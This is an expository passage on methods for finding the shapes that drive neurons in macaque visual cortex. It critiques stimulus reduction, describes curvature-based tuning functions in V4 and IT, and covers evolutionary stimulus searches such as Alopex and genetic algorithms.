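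A greedy search can also give the wrong answer, even with a perfectly reliable cell. Suppose an object has three parts, A, B and C, and a cell fires 50 spikes a second when A appears with B, C or both, and is otherwise silent. If the experimenter deletes B first, the rate stays at 50. Deleting A or C next silences the cell, so the experimenter reports A + C as the critical feature. If the experimenter deletes C first, the same reasoning leads to A + B. Both answers are minimal, since nothing more can be removed without silencing the cell, and the experimenter made no mistake in reaching either. But neither describes the cell correctly, because someone who reads that the critical feature is A + B will expect no response to A + C, which drives the cell just as well.

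A critical feature is defined as the smallest combination of parts that makes the cell fire at its maximum, but greedy deletion guarantees only a combination that cannot lose another part without weakening the response. Suppose another cell fires at its maximum when the image contains A and B, or C, D and E. If the experimenter starts with all five parts and deletes A, the cell keeps firing at its maximum because C, D and E remain. B can then be deleted too, but none of the other three can. The search ends with three parts, although A and B would have been enough.

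Repeating the reduction from the whole picture would help, provided the order changes. For the cell that needs A and either B or C, two runs in random order have an even chance of giving different answers, and three runs would still agree by luck one time in four. But experimenters do not choose the order at random. They are likely to remove colour and texture before they simplify the outline, because a plain silhouette is the natural starting point for work on shape. Suppose a cell responds to a round body if the body is either red or has a stalk. An experimenter who always removes colour first will always end with the round body and stalk and classify the cell as selective for shape. Repeating the reduction in that order will never reveal the error. Because a cell's responses vary, small losses in response can also go unnoticed and add up over many steps.

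### Parts that silence a cell

So far, every part has either helped the cell or made no difference. The cell still needs A and either B or C, but if the object also has a fourth part, D, that lowers the response by 30 spikes a second, the whole object evokes only 20 spikes a second. Deleting D raises the rate to 50. An experimenter who keeps every change that preserves or increases the response will therefore delete D and end with A + B or A + C at the full rate. Reduction can thus remove a suppressive part once the process has begun. Responses often rose during the RIKEN group's reductions, though perhaps partly because the experimenters adjusted the picture's size and orientation as they went.

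The error occurs earlier, when the experimenter chooses which object to reduce. If another object contains a different feature that drives the cell at 30 spikes a second, it will evoke a stronger response than the object with D, and the experimenter will film it instead. The search then ends with the wrong feature and misses the combination in the object with D that would drive the cell at 50 spikes a second. If D suppressed the response completely, the object would seem to have no effect on the cell, and the experimenter would have no reason to simplify it.

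The final report, "A + B", also omits D, so it gives the wrong prediction for every natural object that contains all three. To predict how the cell responds to real objects, an experimenter needs to know both the feature that excites it and the features that suppress it, but the reduction procedure discards the suppressive features once they are identified.

In *Complex objects are represented in macaque inferotemporal cortex*, Tsunoda, Yamane and colleagues (2001) used optical imaging to compare the patches of cortex that a whole object activated with those that a simplified version activated, and they recorded from cells in the patches. If each patch represents one feature, a simplified object should activate some of the original patches and no others. This often happened, but sometimes the simplified object activated patches that had been inactive while the monkey was looking at the whole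 object.

For example, a whole fire extinguisher activated three patches, while its body alone activated two of those and one new patch. Rectangular shapes excited the cells in the new patch, but a curved line inhibited them. The whole fire extinguisher contains both, so the cells behaved like the imaginary cell with part D.

Tsunoda and colleagues wrote that simplification "occasionally" made new columns appear, which seems an understatement given the count in Knoblich and Riesenhuber. Across twelve pairs of original and simplified pictures, simplification only removed patches in five, only added them in two, and did both in five, so new patches appeared in seven of the twelve. Tsunoda and colleagues concluded that an object may be represented by which columns are inactive as well as by which are active. On this view, a list of critical features describes only part of the code.

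### Who chooses the cuts

The experimenter decides what counts as a part, and can remove a stalk, straighten a neck or turn a photograph into a silhouette, all of which a person can name and draw. But a cell might depend on a property that runs through the whole picture and that nobody would think of removing separately. The search would then end with whichever nameable feature came closest. Tanaka's group acknowledged that recording time and the experimenter's imagination limit the simplifications they can try. They were not restricted to outlines, since some of their critical features included a gradual change in brightness, but they described features in terms a person might use when sketching, such as an ellipse with a projection or a star with several points.

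Knoblich and Riesenhuber show that reduction can go badly wrong, using a computer model of the ventral stream in which they knew the units' preferred stimuli exactly. The model passes a picture through layers of units that respond to increasingly complex features. The last of these layers has 256 units, which feed 200 "face units". Knoblich and Riesenhuber set the connections so that each face unit responds maximally (1.0) to one particular face. They then showed the face units the pictures that Tsunoda and colleagues had used.

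One face unit responded weakly to the fire extinguisher, but its response rose as the picture was simplified and was highest for the handle alone. By the rules of reduction, the handle would be the critical feature. Tsunoda and colleagues had tested a real neuron with the same pictures and concluded that it seemed to need sharp protrusions, and an experimenter would have said the same of the model unit. Yet the unit responded about twice as strongly to its own face as to the handle, and the face had no obvious sharp protrusions. Knoblich and Riesenhuber compare the method to looking for a needle in a haystack. Reduction follows a single path through an enormous space of shapes, and that path may not lead to the preferred stimulus even if the response keeps rising along it.

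They also counted how many model units became active or inactive when a picture was simplified. The units' responses are graded, so they counted a unit as active if its response exceeded a chosen threshold. At four of the thresholds they tried, the 200 face units reproduced the experimental result exactly: simplifying the picture only activated units in two pairs of pictures, only inactivated them in five, and did both in five. Other thresholds between 0.1 and 0.7 gave similar numbers. So the appearance of new patches does not prove that each patch represents a simple feature, because units tuned to whole faces can produce the same pattern.

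This objection is serious, though it does not apply equally to every cell. The model unit responded only weakly to the whole fire extinguisher, and Tanaka's procedure starts with the best of many objects. If the starting set had included a face like the preferred one, the experimenter would have chosen it and probably never reached the handle. The demonstration therefore matters most for cells whose preferred object is missing from the starting set, but an experimenter cannot tell which cells these are. The modellers knew that the maximum response was 1.0, whereas an experimenter recording from a real neuron cannot distinguish half the maximal response from the maximum if no stimulus has yet evoked a stronger one. The model also shows only that face-tuned units could produce these data, not that the cells in Tsunoda and colleagues' patches were tuned to faces or to any other whole object.

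The tests done after the reduction offer one reply to the objection. The pear cell stopped responding when its critical feature had a square head and lost most of its response when the neck was straight. If the feature had only vaguely resembled what the cell preferred, small changes would be less likely to matter so much. These tests can also uncover errors caused by the order of the cuts, as long as the experimenter puts deleted parts back or swaps one part for another. But like the controls in the 1984 survey, they cover only stimuli similar to one that has already worked. The model's face unit might have passed a similar test with the handle, because small changes to a stimulus can sharply reduce the response even when a very different stimulus would produce a stronger one.

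Even when removing parts of an object leads to the right stimulus, it can mislead experimenters about which feature of that stimulus drives the cell. *Population coding of object images based on visual features*, the abstract of a conference talk, reports patches in IT that were activated by an object but by none of its parts alone. Cells there responded to the spatial arrangement of two parts and were insensitive to the parts' shapes. Because such a cell stops responding when either part is removed, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that it needs both shapes. Discovering that the shapes don't matter requires replacing the parts with different ones in the same positions.

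Neighbouring cells provide more independent evidence for the reduced feature. After Fujita and colleagues optimised the stimulus for one cell, a second cell that had played no part in the optimisation also responded to it. The same feature darkened a patch of cortex half a millimetre wide, which requires many active cells. Either result would be unlikely if the feature merely reflected the experimenter's taste in drawings or a run of lucky trials. Nor did the feature simply excite every cell in TE, because recordings along slanting tracks found that cells a few hundred micrometres away did not respond to it.

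Sato, Uchida and Tanifuji (2008) point out in *Cortical Columnar Organization Is Reconsidered in Inferior Temporal Cortex* that nearby IT cells often respond to different objects, which complicates the earlier finding that neighbours have matching preferences. They used optical imaging to locate columns and compared individual cells within and across them. The disagreement may come partly from the stimuli. Two cells might both respond to star-like outlines but prefer different numbers of points. They will look similar when tested with drawings based on one cell's preferred star, but unrelated when tested with a fixed set of photographs, in which five-pointed and eight-pointed stars appear in different objects.

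In his keynote at *The 13th Annual Asia Pacific Conference on Vision, 2017*, Tanaka describes recordings from about 50 cells in a small region of IT, tested with 850 object images, 50 from each of 17 categories. Most pairs of cells responded to similar categories. Within a category that drove both cells, many pairs also responded best to the same members, but others did not, and some had complementary preferences. He suggests that groups of cells with different preferred features lie together because the features belong to the same category of object. RIKEN's account of a 2013 paper by Sato and colleagues likewise describes a category-selective region as made up of smaller clusters selective for particular features.

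Tanaka still holds that moderately complex features determine the selectivity of single cells, and he finds categories only in the pattern of activity across many cells. His group recorded the responses of 674 IT cells to 1,084 images, testing only one or two cells at a time over several months, and found that objects from the same category tended to evoke similar patterns across the cells. So category-like behaviour in IT does not by itself refute the idea that single cells are selective for critical features.

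When neighbouring cells respond to the same feature, their agreement shows that the feature drives cells in that part of the cortex, but not that it is the best stimulus for them. All the cells in a column might prefer a complex shape that nobody has shown them, and respond to a drawn ellipse because it resembles that shape. More recordings of the same kind would not rule this out. An experimenter would have to include shapes chosen without regard to what the first cell had already responded to.

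## Parametric sets of shapes

A parametric shape set meets that requirement, because experimenters design the shapes before they know what a cell responds to. They choose a few dimensions, such as how sharply an outline curves and where on the outline the curve lies, and build shapes that cover each dimension in steps. They show every shape to every cell and fit a tuning function, a formula that predicts the cell's firing rate from a shape's values on those dimensions. Many of the shapes will hardly drive a given cell, but the weak responses show how selective it is. Because of the curse of dimensionality, though, experimenters can vary only a few dimensions and have to guess beforehand which ones affect the cell's firing.

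### Outlines as sums of waves

Gross's group tried this in IT in the early 1980s, around the time of the 14-object survey. They needed dimensions that could describe any closed outline, and they chose Fourier descriptors. Imagine walking once around an outline at a steady speed while noting your heading. On a circle, your heading turns at a constant rate. On any other outline, it runs ahead of this steady turn in some places and falls behind in others, and the pattern repeats on every lap. A repeating pattern of this kind is equal to a sum of waves. If t is the share of the lap completed, running from 0 to 2π, the difference d between your heading and the steady turn is

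d(t) = A₁ cos(t − a₁) + A₂ cos(2t − a₂) + A₃ cos(3t − a₃) + …,

apart from a constant that only rotates the shape. Each wave has a frequency (the number of waves per lap), an amplitude A, and a phase a, which sets where on the outline its peaks fall. An outline with only the wave of frequency 2 is a stretched circle. With frequency 3 it has three bulges, and with frequency 4 it has four. A larger amplitude makes the bulges more pronounced. Because t measures a share of the lap and not a distance, moving or enlarging the shape changes none of these numbers.

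In *Shape recognition and inferior temporal neurons*, Schwartz, Desimone and colleagues (1983) recorded the responses of IT cells to shapes that varied systematically in this way. Many cells were selective for a specific boundary curvature and stayed selective when the shape changed in size or position. Tanaka writes that some cells responded only to a particular range of frequencies.

Fourier descriptors would be even more useful if a cell's response to a combination of waves were the sum of its responses to each wave. A linear cell that fires 30 spikes a second to an outline of frequency 2 and 10 to an outline of frequency 4 would fire 40 to the outline that combines both. An experimenter could then measure the responses to a few dozen simple outlines and calculate the response to any other. Albright and Gross tested composite outlines in 1990, and by Tanaka's account, the response of a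 TE cell was far from the linear combination of its responses to the components. Tanaka concluded that the code in IT is not based on Fourier descriptors.

That result rules out a linear code, but not the tuning that Schwartz and colleagues had measured. A cell that prefers four bulges to two still does, but the meaning of that preference is much less clear. Suppose a cell responds to any outline with a sharp point at the top. Among outlines with a single frequency, it will respond most to the one with the most suitable point there, and the experimenter will report that the cell is tuned to that frequency. The report is accurate for the shapes tested but will fail for a composite outline, where a second wave may sharpen or flatten the point.

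Fourier descriptors are still a convenient way to make stimuli. For example, the experimenters in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks* used them to make irregular shapes, some of which they made more complex by adding higher-frequency waves. Making stimuli this way requires no assumption about how the brain describes an outline.

### Curved gratings in V4

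Gratings, or patterns of repeated stripes, were a standard stimulus for studying the early visual areas, where cells respond to stripes of a certain orientation and width. To study V4, Gallant and colleagues (1993) added polar gratings, such as concentric rings, and hyperbolic gratings, whose stripes bend away from the centre, to the usual straight ones, which they called Cartesian gratings. Some V4 cells responded more strongly to concentric or hyperbolic stripes than to straight ones.

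Tanaka compares this result with his own group's reductions in V4 and TEO. The critical features they found there included concentric stripes, but were far more varied than the gratings. Both methods therefore provide evidence that some cells need curved patterns, but a set of gratings can miss a cell's preferred stimulus. If a cell responds best to a coloured disk with a notch, testing it with gratings will reveal only a weak preference for the grating that most resembles the disk.

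### Closed shapes made from angles and curves

In 1999, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor, at Johns Hopkins University, studied responses to parts of an outline by testing 152 V4 cells with isolated angles and curves. About a third of the cells were systematically tuned to these features, and these cells favoured convex features, which bulge outwards, over concave ones, which dent inwards. However, a cell that responds to an isolated corner might behave differently when the corner is part of a complete outline, such as a star.

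Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, built closed silhouettes from sharp convex angles, medium and broad convex curves, and medium and broad concave curves. Most shapes had two, three or four convex projections, at least 90 degrees apart as seen from the centre, and appeared at up to eight orientations. The full set of 366 stimuli had no sharp concave angles, because these would have enlarged it further and earlier results suggested that V4 cells favour convex features.

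Two awake monkeys looked at a small spot while the shapes appeared one at a time at the centre of the cell's receptive field, in a colour that drove the cell. Each shape stayed on for half a second, and a quarter-second gap followed. At that rate, five presentations of the whole set take about 23 minutes, not counting breaks. The experimenters completed all five for 91 of the 109 cells they reported, and three or four for the rest.

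One cell responded strongly to crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pronged shapes. The effective shapes all had a convex projection near the bottom left, and the cell responded best when this projection ended in a sharp angle. An experimenter who had tested it only with a crescent might have called it a crescent cell. Another cell responded to a shape with a concavity on its right side but not to an almost identical shape with a convexity there. Cells typically responded to varied shapes, and only two of the 109 cells gave all their responses above half the maximum to shapes with the same number of projections.

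### Predicting a response from the best fragment

To fit a tuning function, Pasupathy and Connor divided each outline into four to eight fragments of roughly constant curvature. They described each fragment by two numbers. The first is its angular position θ as seen from the shape's centre of mass, with 0° at the right, 90° at the top and 180° at the left. The second is its curvature c. An angle has infinite curvature, so they converted the raw curvature C to a limited scale:

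c = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.125C)) − 1.

A straight edge (C = 0) has c = 0. A sharp convex angle has c = 1, and a sharp concave angle would have c = −1. The values in the stimulus set ran from −0.31 to 1.

The predicted response to a shape is then

r = max over fragments p of [k × e^(−(c_p − c₀)²/2s²) × e^(−(θ_p − θ₀)²/2w²)].

The two exponential terms are Gaussians, or bell curves. The first is highest when the fragment has the cell's preferred curvature c₀, and the second when the fragment lies at the preferred position θ₀. The standard deviations s and w set how quickly the response falls off in each dimension, and k is the response to a perfect match. The computer adjusts these five numbers to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and observed responses.

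For the cell that responded to projections at the bottom left, the best fit had c₀ = 1, s = 0.42, θ₀ = 229.6° and w = 26.7°. A fragment with a curvature of 0.58 and a position of 256.3° is one standard deviation off in both dimensions, so each Gaussian equals e^(−1/2), or 0.61. The formula multiplies them, which gives a predicted response of e^(−1), or 37 per cent of the peak. Because of this multiplication, the model predicts almost no response to a fragment that has the ideal curvature but is far from the preferred position.

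"Max" means that only the best-matching fragment counts. One of the shapes had three sharp corners, at 0°, 135° and 225°, with shallow concavities between them. The corner at 225° predicts 99 per cent of the peak because it lies close to the cell's preferred position. The other two predict less than 1 per cent each, so the prediction for the whole shape is 99 per cent. Rotating the shape by 45° moves its corners to 45°, 180° and 270°, which predict about 0, 18 and 32 per cent, so the prediction for the shape falls to 32 per cent. Adding up the fragments would give about 50 per cent. Pasupathy and Connor also tried adding and obtained similar tuning functions, so their data do not strongly favour either rule.

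Many cells' responses also depended on the fragments next to the preferred one. The bottom-left cell responded much more when the fragment anticlockwise from the corner was concave than when it was convex. Pasupathy and Connor therefore fitted a second function with two more dimensions, for the curvatures of the two neighbouring fragments. They also fitted functions based on the orientation of edges or of the shape's long axis, to see whether ordinary orientation tuning could explain the responses. For each function, they calculated the correlation between predicted and observed responses.

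| Dimensions of the tuning function | Median correlation across 109 cells |
| --- | --- |
| Curvature and angular position | 0.46 |
| The same, plus the curvature of both neighbours | 0.57 |
| Sum of two such functions, each positive or negative | 0.64 |
| Orientation of nearly straight edges | 0.21 |
| Edge orientation, plus which side of the edge is brighter | 0.29 |
| Orientation of the long axis and degree of elongation | 0.24 |
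| Orientation of the long axis, length and width | 0.29 |

The advantage of curvature did not come from a more flexible formula, because the function in the first row has five adjustable parameters and the one in the last row has seven.

A median correlation of 0.57 means that the function accounts for about 32 per cent of the variance. With five presentations per shape, much of the variance is noise. Pasupathy and Connor estimated the noise at 41.6 per cent of the total on average, which leaves 58.4 per cent for any description to explain. The median function captured about 55 per cent of that explainable variance.

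They also used held-out prediction, which tests a description on responses that were not used to make it. They fitted the function that included the neighbours to a random two-thirds of the shapes and predicted the responses to the remaining third. The median correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.61 for the shapes used in the fit. This is good evidence that the functions did not merely fit noise, but weaker evidence about shapes in general, because the held-out shapes came from the same set and consisted of the same few angles and curves. A random split also puts some orientations of a shape into the fitted group and others into the test group. An experimenter would have to test photographs of natural objects, such as leaves, to find out whether the function holds for them.

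### Reconstructing a shape from 109 cells

If each V4 cell signals one fragment of an outline, many cells together should signal the whole of it. Pasupathy and Connor (2002), in *Population coding of shape in area V4*, tested this with the same recordings. For a given shape, each cell in effect votes for its preferred fragment, with a weight equal to its response. The strength of the population's signal for curvature c at position θ is

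P(c, θ) = Σ rᵢ Gᵢ(c, θ) / Σ Gᵢ(c, θ),

where rᵢ is the response of cell i to the shape and Gᵢ is a small bell-shaped bump centred on that cell's preferred curvature and position. P is thus a weighted average of the responses of cells with preferences close to (c, θ). If two cells are equally close and fire 30 and 10 spikes a second, P is 20. Dividing by ΣGᵢ prevents a fragment from seeming strongly represented only because many of the recorded cells happened to prefer it.

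The sample of 109 cells was too small to cover every combination of curvature and position, so the researchers added seven simulated copies of each cell, rotated in 45-degree steps, for a total of 872. They had tested the shapes at the same 45-degree steps, so they could take each copy's responses from the original cell's responses to rotated shapes. This assumed that V4 contains similar cells for every position around the outline. They report that the results were qualitatively similar without the copies.

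For a shape like a squashed raindrop, the surface P had peaks for the sharp point at the top, the rounded corners at the sides, the broad curve at the bottom and the two dents between the point and the corners. A computer then drew a smooth outline to match the peaks. The original shape was recognisable in this outline, though it was somewhat lopsided and too sharply curved at the bottom. Across all 49 basic shapes, the peaks differed from the true outline by a median of 4 degrees in position and 0.07 on the curvature scale.

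These errors are small, but they don't reflect features of the shape that produced no peak in P, because the measure only compares each peak with the nearest point on the true outline. The preferred fragments also came from fits to all 366 stimuli, including the shapes to be reconstructed. This probably matters less, since each shape in one orientation was only one of those stimuli. Readers can check for missing features, such as corners, in the reconstructed outlines. Most of the outlines had the main features, although the population did not always distinguish sharp convexities from medium ones.

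The existence of separate peaks may be the more interesting result. Pasupathy and Connor argue that if V4 cells responded to whole shapes rather than parts, averaging their preferred fragments would have produced a flat or noisy surface. The argument is reasonable for the population, but individual cells could still be large exceptions. The two-dimensional functions left between 34 and 99 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the cell, and the reconstruction included all the cells.

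### Combinations of fragments in posterior IT

Brincat and Connor (2004) extended the approach to the next stage, posterior IT. They tested cells with a large set of silhouettes that varied along several shape dimensions. According to Elder's summary of the study in *Shape from Contour* (2018), most cells had more complex preferences than V4 cells. The models that fitted their responses combined two to four curved fragments, each with its own position and orientation relative to the object. Some fragments raised a cell's response and others lowered it.

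A cell could combine its responses to fragments linearly or nonlinearly. Let A and B be numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how well a shape matches each of two preferred fragments. A cell with the response 20A + 20B fires 20 spikes a second to either fragment alone and 40 to both. A cell with the response 40AB also fires 40 to both, but it is silent when either is missing. As this example suggests, cells with a substantial nonlinear part tended to be more selective. Tanaka's pear cell, which responded to neither the head nor the body alone, behaved like the second kind.

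Reduction discards the parts of a shape that suppress a neuron's response. In a parametric set, such a part appears in some shapes and not in others, so the fit can give it a negative weight. Suppressive fragments were also found in V4, where adding a second function significantly improved the fit for 80 of Pasupathy and Connor's 109 cells. The second function was negative for 29 of those 80.

Connor (2007) notes that IT cells, like V4 cells, respond differently to convex and concave contours, and that both areas devote more of their activity to high curvature. This similarity supports the idea that IT cells build their preferences from V4 signals. But the same laboratory had tested both areas with silhouettes and described the responses in terms of curvature, so some of the similarity might come from the method.

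### Bias from the choice of dimensions

A fitted function can reveal tuning only along the dimensions that the experimenter varied. All 366 shapes in the V4 study had a uniform colour and no internal texture, and the monkeys saw them at one distance and at a size that depended only on the location of the receptive field. A cell that needs a gradient of brightness across a surface would have responded weakly to all of them, or perhaps moderately to a few, in which case the fitted tuning function for curvature would have described a minor part of its behaviour. Pasupathy and Connor write that many V4 cells must respond best to objects outside their set.

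The choice of shapes also affects comparisons between descriptions. The set varied curvature widely but contained no perfectly straight edges, so the functions for edge orientation had to rely on broad curves. A set of bars and rectangles would have shifted the comparison in favor of orientation. The table above shows that curvature predicts responses to these shapes better than orientation does, but a different set could narrow the gap or reverse it.

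When two dimensions vary together in a stimulus set, tuning to one can look like tuning to the other. In the V4 shapes, every projection pointed away from the centre, so a corner at the bottom left also pointed to the bottom left. A cell that responded to any corner pointing to the bottom left would therefore have received the same tuning function as a cell that responded to any corner located there, and no analysis of the original responses could fully distinguish the two.

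Pasupathy and Connor therefore tested 29 cells that preferred sharp convex angles, using teardrops whose tips pointed in different directions and were shifted sideways by different amounts. If only the tip's direction mattered, a cell's best direction would be the same for every sideways shift. If the tip's position mattered, the best direction would change with the shift, because a tip turned one way must be shifted the other way to stay in place. The best direction changed in this way in 23 of the 29 cells, which suggests that for most of them position was not merely a substitute for direction. The tip's angular position also predicted responses better than its sideways shift did in 20 cells, with median correlations of 0.61 for angular position and 0.23 for sideways shift.

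A cell might also respond to a corner because the corner falls on an especially sensitive spot in its receptive field. To test this, the experimenters moved an effective and an ineffective shape around the receptive fields of 33 cells. The responses changed with location, but the shape with the preferred fragment always evoked the strongest response. Both controls required stimuli outside the original set, and the experimenters could design them only because they had noticed which dimensions were confounded, so this approach leaves unsuspected confounds uncontrolled.

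The choice of cells introduced another bias. Pasupathy and Connor isolated 409 neurons and used preliminary tests to pick 222 that responded to curves, angles, ellipses or stars. They often passed over cells that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of a bar, because the full test took so long. They completed it for 109 of the 222. The two-dimensional function fitted 101 of these significantly, which is 93 per cent of the fully tested cells but 25 per cent of those isolated. If the 113 cells they could not study for long enough had behaved like the 109, and none of the 187 rejected cells had fitted, the figure for V4 would be about 50 per cent. Pasupathy and Connor say that an unbiased sample would contain many cells strongly tuned to linear orientation.

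With 366 shapes, a fit can be statistically significant even when the correlation is weak, so the size of the correlation is more informative than the number of cells that pass the test. The functions for edge orientation, for example, were significant for 73 of the same 109 cells, with a median correlation of 0.21.

### Testing curvature against other descriptions

Researchers can check their choice of dimensions by testing whether a different set explains the same responses. Oleskiw et al. (2014) compared the curvature model with a spectral model, which describes an image by how much fine or coarse striping it contains at each orientation. The spectral model extends the standard description of V1 cells and can handle any image, including a photograph, without a traced outline. If it had fitted the responses as well, there would have been no need to add curvature.

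The spectral model leaves out phase, which is where the stripes lie. Rotating an image by 180 degrees keeps the orientation and width of each stripe, so the model predicts the same response. A shape with its only corner at the bottom left should therefore drive a cell as well as the same shape rotated to put the corner at the top right. The curvature fits contradict this for most cells. In 86 of the 109 cells, the standard deviation for angular position was below 90 degrees. Even at 90 degrees, the fit predicts that a fragment on the side of the shape opposite the preferred position will evoke only e^(−2), or 14 per cent, of the peak response.

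Oleskiw et al. found that the spectral model fitted poorly for the cells that the curvature model fitted best, but was appropriate for a subset of V4 cells that appeared to be tuned to orientation. They concluded that fully explaining shape in V4 requires models that preserve phase and perhaps also separate objects from their background. Because they tested both models on earlier recordings of responses to parametric shapes, their comparison shows which model better describes those cells, but not whether the same result would hold for cells that the original experimenters passed over.

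Nandy and colleagues (2013), in *The Fine Structure of Shape Tuning in Area V4*, tested the curvature account by mapping shape preferences at many closely spaced points within the receptive field. Cells that preferred straight contours preferred nearly the same orientation at every point. In cells that preferred strongly curved contours, the preferred orientation changed from point to point, and the preference for a particular curve held over only a small area. A cell could acquire such a preference simply by pooling signals from cells earlier in the visual pathway, each tuned to one orientation at one place, if those orientations follow an arc.

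The curvature functions still predict the responses to whole silhouettes, but this finding means that a cell can be tuned to curvature in one experiment and to a patchwork of orientations in another, depending on the scale at which the experimenters vary the stimulus. It also limits the claim that V4 cells respond to a fragment's position on the object regardless of where the object falls. In the fine maps, as in Pasupathy and Connor's position test, the best stimulus generally evoked a stronger response than the worst one across the receptive field, but a cell can keep that order while its exact preference changes.

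### Peaks at the edge of the set

Many V4 cells had a fitted peak at or near a curvature of 1, the sharpest angle possible. A few peaks fell below −0.31, outside the range of concave curves in the set. Pasupathy and Connor explain that these cells' responses matched the flank of a bell curve, so the peak's location is an extrapolation. The lack of sharp concave angles might have exaggerated the preference for convex shapes, although their 1999 study included such angles and found the same preference.

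The problem is more obvious in IT. Kayaert and colleagues (2005) took triangles and rectangles and bent, tapered, fattened or thinned them by degrees. Elder reports that the cells' responses tended to rise steadily along a dimension instead of peaking in the middle, so the preferred shape was usually the most distorted one in the set. Elder suggests that this reflects efficient coding, in which the brain uses few spikes for common shapes and more for unusual ones. The finding resembles DiMattina and Zhang's result for simple networks, but theirs applies only to raw inputs, not to a dimension such as bending.

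The most bent rectangle in the set is the preferred stimulus only because the experimenters tested none that were more bent. They could extend the range, but that would take more shapes, most of which a given cell won't respond to. The direction to extend it also differs from cell to cell, and the experimenters learn it only from the responses, after they have fixed the set.

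## Evolving shapes from a neuron's responses

An experimenter can avoid the limits of a fixed set by making new shapes during the recording, each derived from shapes the cell has already responded to. The search then moves towards shapes that drive the cell, including ones the experimenter had not planned to test. A computer has to run the search, because nobody could design, show and rank several hundred shapes by hand during one recording.

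### Alopex and the single moving point

Harth and Tzanakou published an early method of this kind in 1974. They called it Alopex, for "algorithm of pattern extraction", and applied it to cells in the frog's visual tectum, a midbrain area that receives signals from the eyes. Suppose the stimulus is a grid of dots whose brightness a computer controls. At each step the computer changes all the dots slightly and counts the cell's spikes. It then calculates the next change for each dot:

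next change = g × (last change in the dot) × (last change in the firing rate) + random noise,

where g is a small constant that sets the size of the steps.

For example, suppose g is 0.1, dot 1 has just become 2 units brighter, dot 2 has become 2 units darker, and the cell fired 5 more spikes than before. Before adding the noise, the formula makes dot 1 brighter and dot 2 darker by 1 more unit each. If dot 2 had nothing to do with the increase in spikes, changing it was a mistake, but the opposite mistake is just as likely at a later step, so these mistakes tend to cancel over many steps. A dot that does affect the cell changes in the same direction more often than not, and a pattern gradually emerges.

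In *The Alopex process*, Tzanakou, Michalak and Harth (1979) checked the method by comparing its patterns with maps they made by moving a small spot of light across the visual field. The correlations were generally between 0.3 and 0.5, but reached 0.9 in some cases when they smoothed the Alopex patterns or averaged several of them, so a single raw pattern contained a lot of noise. A perfect match was unlikely even without noise, because a map made with one spot at a time cannot show which combinations of spots a cell prefers. DiMattina and Zhang report that related methods later recovered known properties of cells in the primary visual cortex, such as orientation preference.

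Alopex moves a single stimulus through the space of possible patterns, so where it ends can depend on where it starts. Imagine a cell that fires up to 30 spikes a second to a disk and up to 50 to a star, but hardly responds to anything in between. A search that starts near the disk climbs to 30 spikes a second, and then every small change lowers the rate. The disk is a local maximum, better than similar stimuli but not the best overall. The random noise could carry the search from the disk to the star, but only through a series of changes that weaken the response. An experimenter who has never seen the cell respond to a star has no reason to doubt the result.

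A genetic algorithm reduces this risk by starting with many stimuli at once. In the standard form that DiMattina and Zhang describe, each stimulus survives with a probability proportional to the firing rate it evokes. The computer then mixes the survivors' parameters (crossing-over) and randomly alters some of them to create the next generation.

If one random shape in ten is similar enough to the star for small improvements to lead there, a first generation of 50 will almost certainly include one. If only one in a thousand is close enough, the chance is about 5 per cent. A small starting set of objects misses the most selective cells for the same reason. Starting with many stimuli therefore reduces the risk of getting stuck at a local maximum but doesn't eliminate it.

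Researchers tried the method on hearing before using it to study complex shape. They evolved tones with four adjustable parameters for cells in the inferior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that processes sound, and the best tones agreed with tuning functions measured in the traditional way. This check isn't possible for solid objects, which take dozens of parameters to describe, because there is no traditional measurement to compare with. DiMattina and Zhang point out that it is hard to say which search method works best until someone compares them on the same simulated problems.

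### Fifty random shapes and their descendants

Connor's laboratory adopted an evolutionary search because it wanted to study solid shapes, which vary in too many ways for a fixed set. Yamane, Carlson and colleagues (2008), in *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from the central and anterior parts of IT while two monkeys looked at a small spot. The computer made each shape by deforming an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. It conveyed depth through shading and through binocular disparity, the slight difference between the images that the two eyes receive. The experimenters first chose whichever of seven colours suited the cell, and then ran the search as follows:

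1. Create 50 random shapes and show each one five times, for 750 milliseconds at a time with gaps of 250 milliseconds.
2. Average the responses, rank the shapes and divide the ranking into ten bins of equal size.
3. For the next generation of 50, create 5 to 10 new random shapes.
4. Make the remaining shapes by morphing earlier ones, and take the same number of parents from each bin.
5. Morph either one part of the parent or its whole form, with equal probability. The stronger the response to the parent, the smaller the change.
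6. Show the new generation, rank it together with all the earlier ones, and repeat until there have been 8 to 10 generations.
7. If the cell is still available, start again from 50 new random shapes.

Showing one generation takes just over four minutes, not counting breaks. The last step produces a second lineage that shares no ancestors with the first.

The method only loosely resembles biological evolution. DiMattina and Zhang write that crossing-over combines the features of different stimuli, but the published procedure does not include it. Each descendant has a single parent, and new combinations arise because a morph can add features that the parent lacked.

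It is also unclear how strongly the search favoured successful parents. Yamane and colleagues write in their results that shapes with higher responses were more likely to have descendants. But in the procedure in their methods, the second generation typically contains four descendants from the five shapes in the top bin and four from the five in the bottom bin, so every shape has the same chance. Both descriptions could be true if each bin covered an equal range of firing rates, because the top bins would then usually contain few shapes, and each would have more descendants.

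Even with ten equal bins, the search would gradually move towards stronger responses, because the size of the change depends on the parent. A shape that evokes 40 spikes a second changes a quarter as much as one that evokes 10. Descendants of shapes that evoke strong responses therefore tend to keep the features that made those shapes effective, while descendants of weak shapes vary almost as widely as new random ones. When a descendant evokes a stronger response than its parent, it joins the top bin and can become a parent.

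### Why weak shapes become parents

Yamane and colleagues wanted to map a neuron's whole tuning function, including the slopes on either side of its peak. They argue that a single best stimulus cannot show what information a cell encodes. An experimenter who wanted only the highest possible response would instead breed from the best shapes and discard the rest.

Suppose the best shape so far has a sharp corner at the upper right and evokes 50 spikes a second. If all the later shapes keep the corner, the experimenter cannot tell whether it matters. Suppose instead that one descendant has a blunter corner and evokes 30 spikes a second, another has the corner lower down and evokes 10, and a third has a different base and still evokes 50. The first two show how precisely the cell is tuned to the corner, and the third shows that the base is irrelevant. In any generation, only a few descendants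 evoked stronger responses than before, but Yamane and colleagues call the weaker responses essential for finding the limits of the cell's tuning.

Breeding from the bottom bins can also help when a shape contains a feature that excites the neuron but another part suppresses the response, because a morph may remove the suppressive part. Reduction started with the most effective object, so it would have excluded such a shape.

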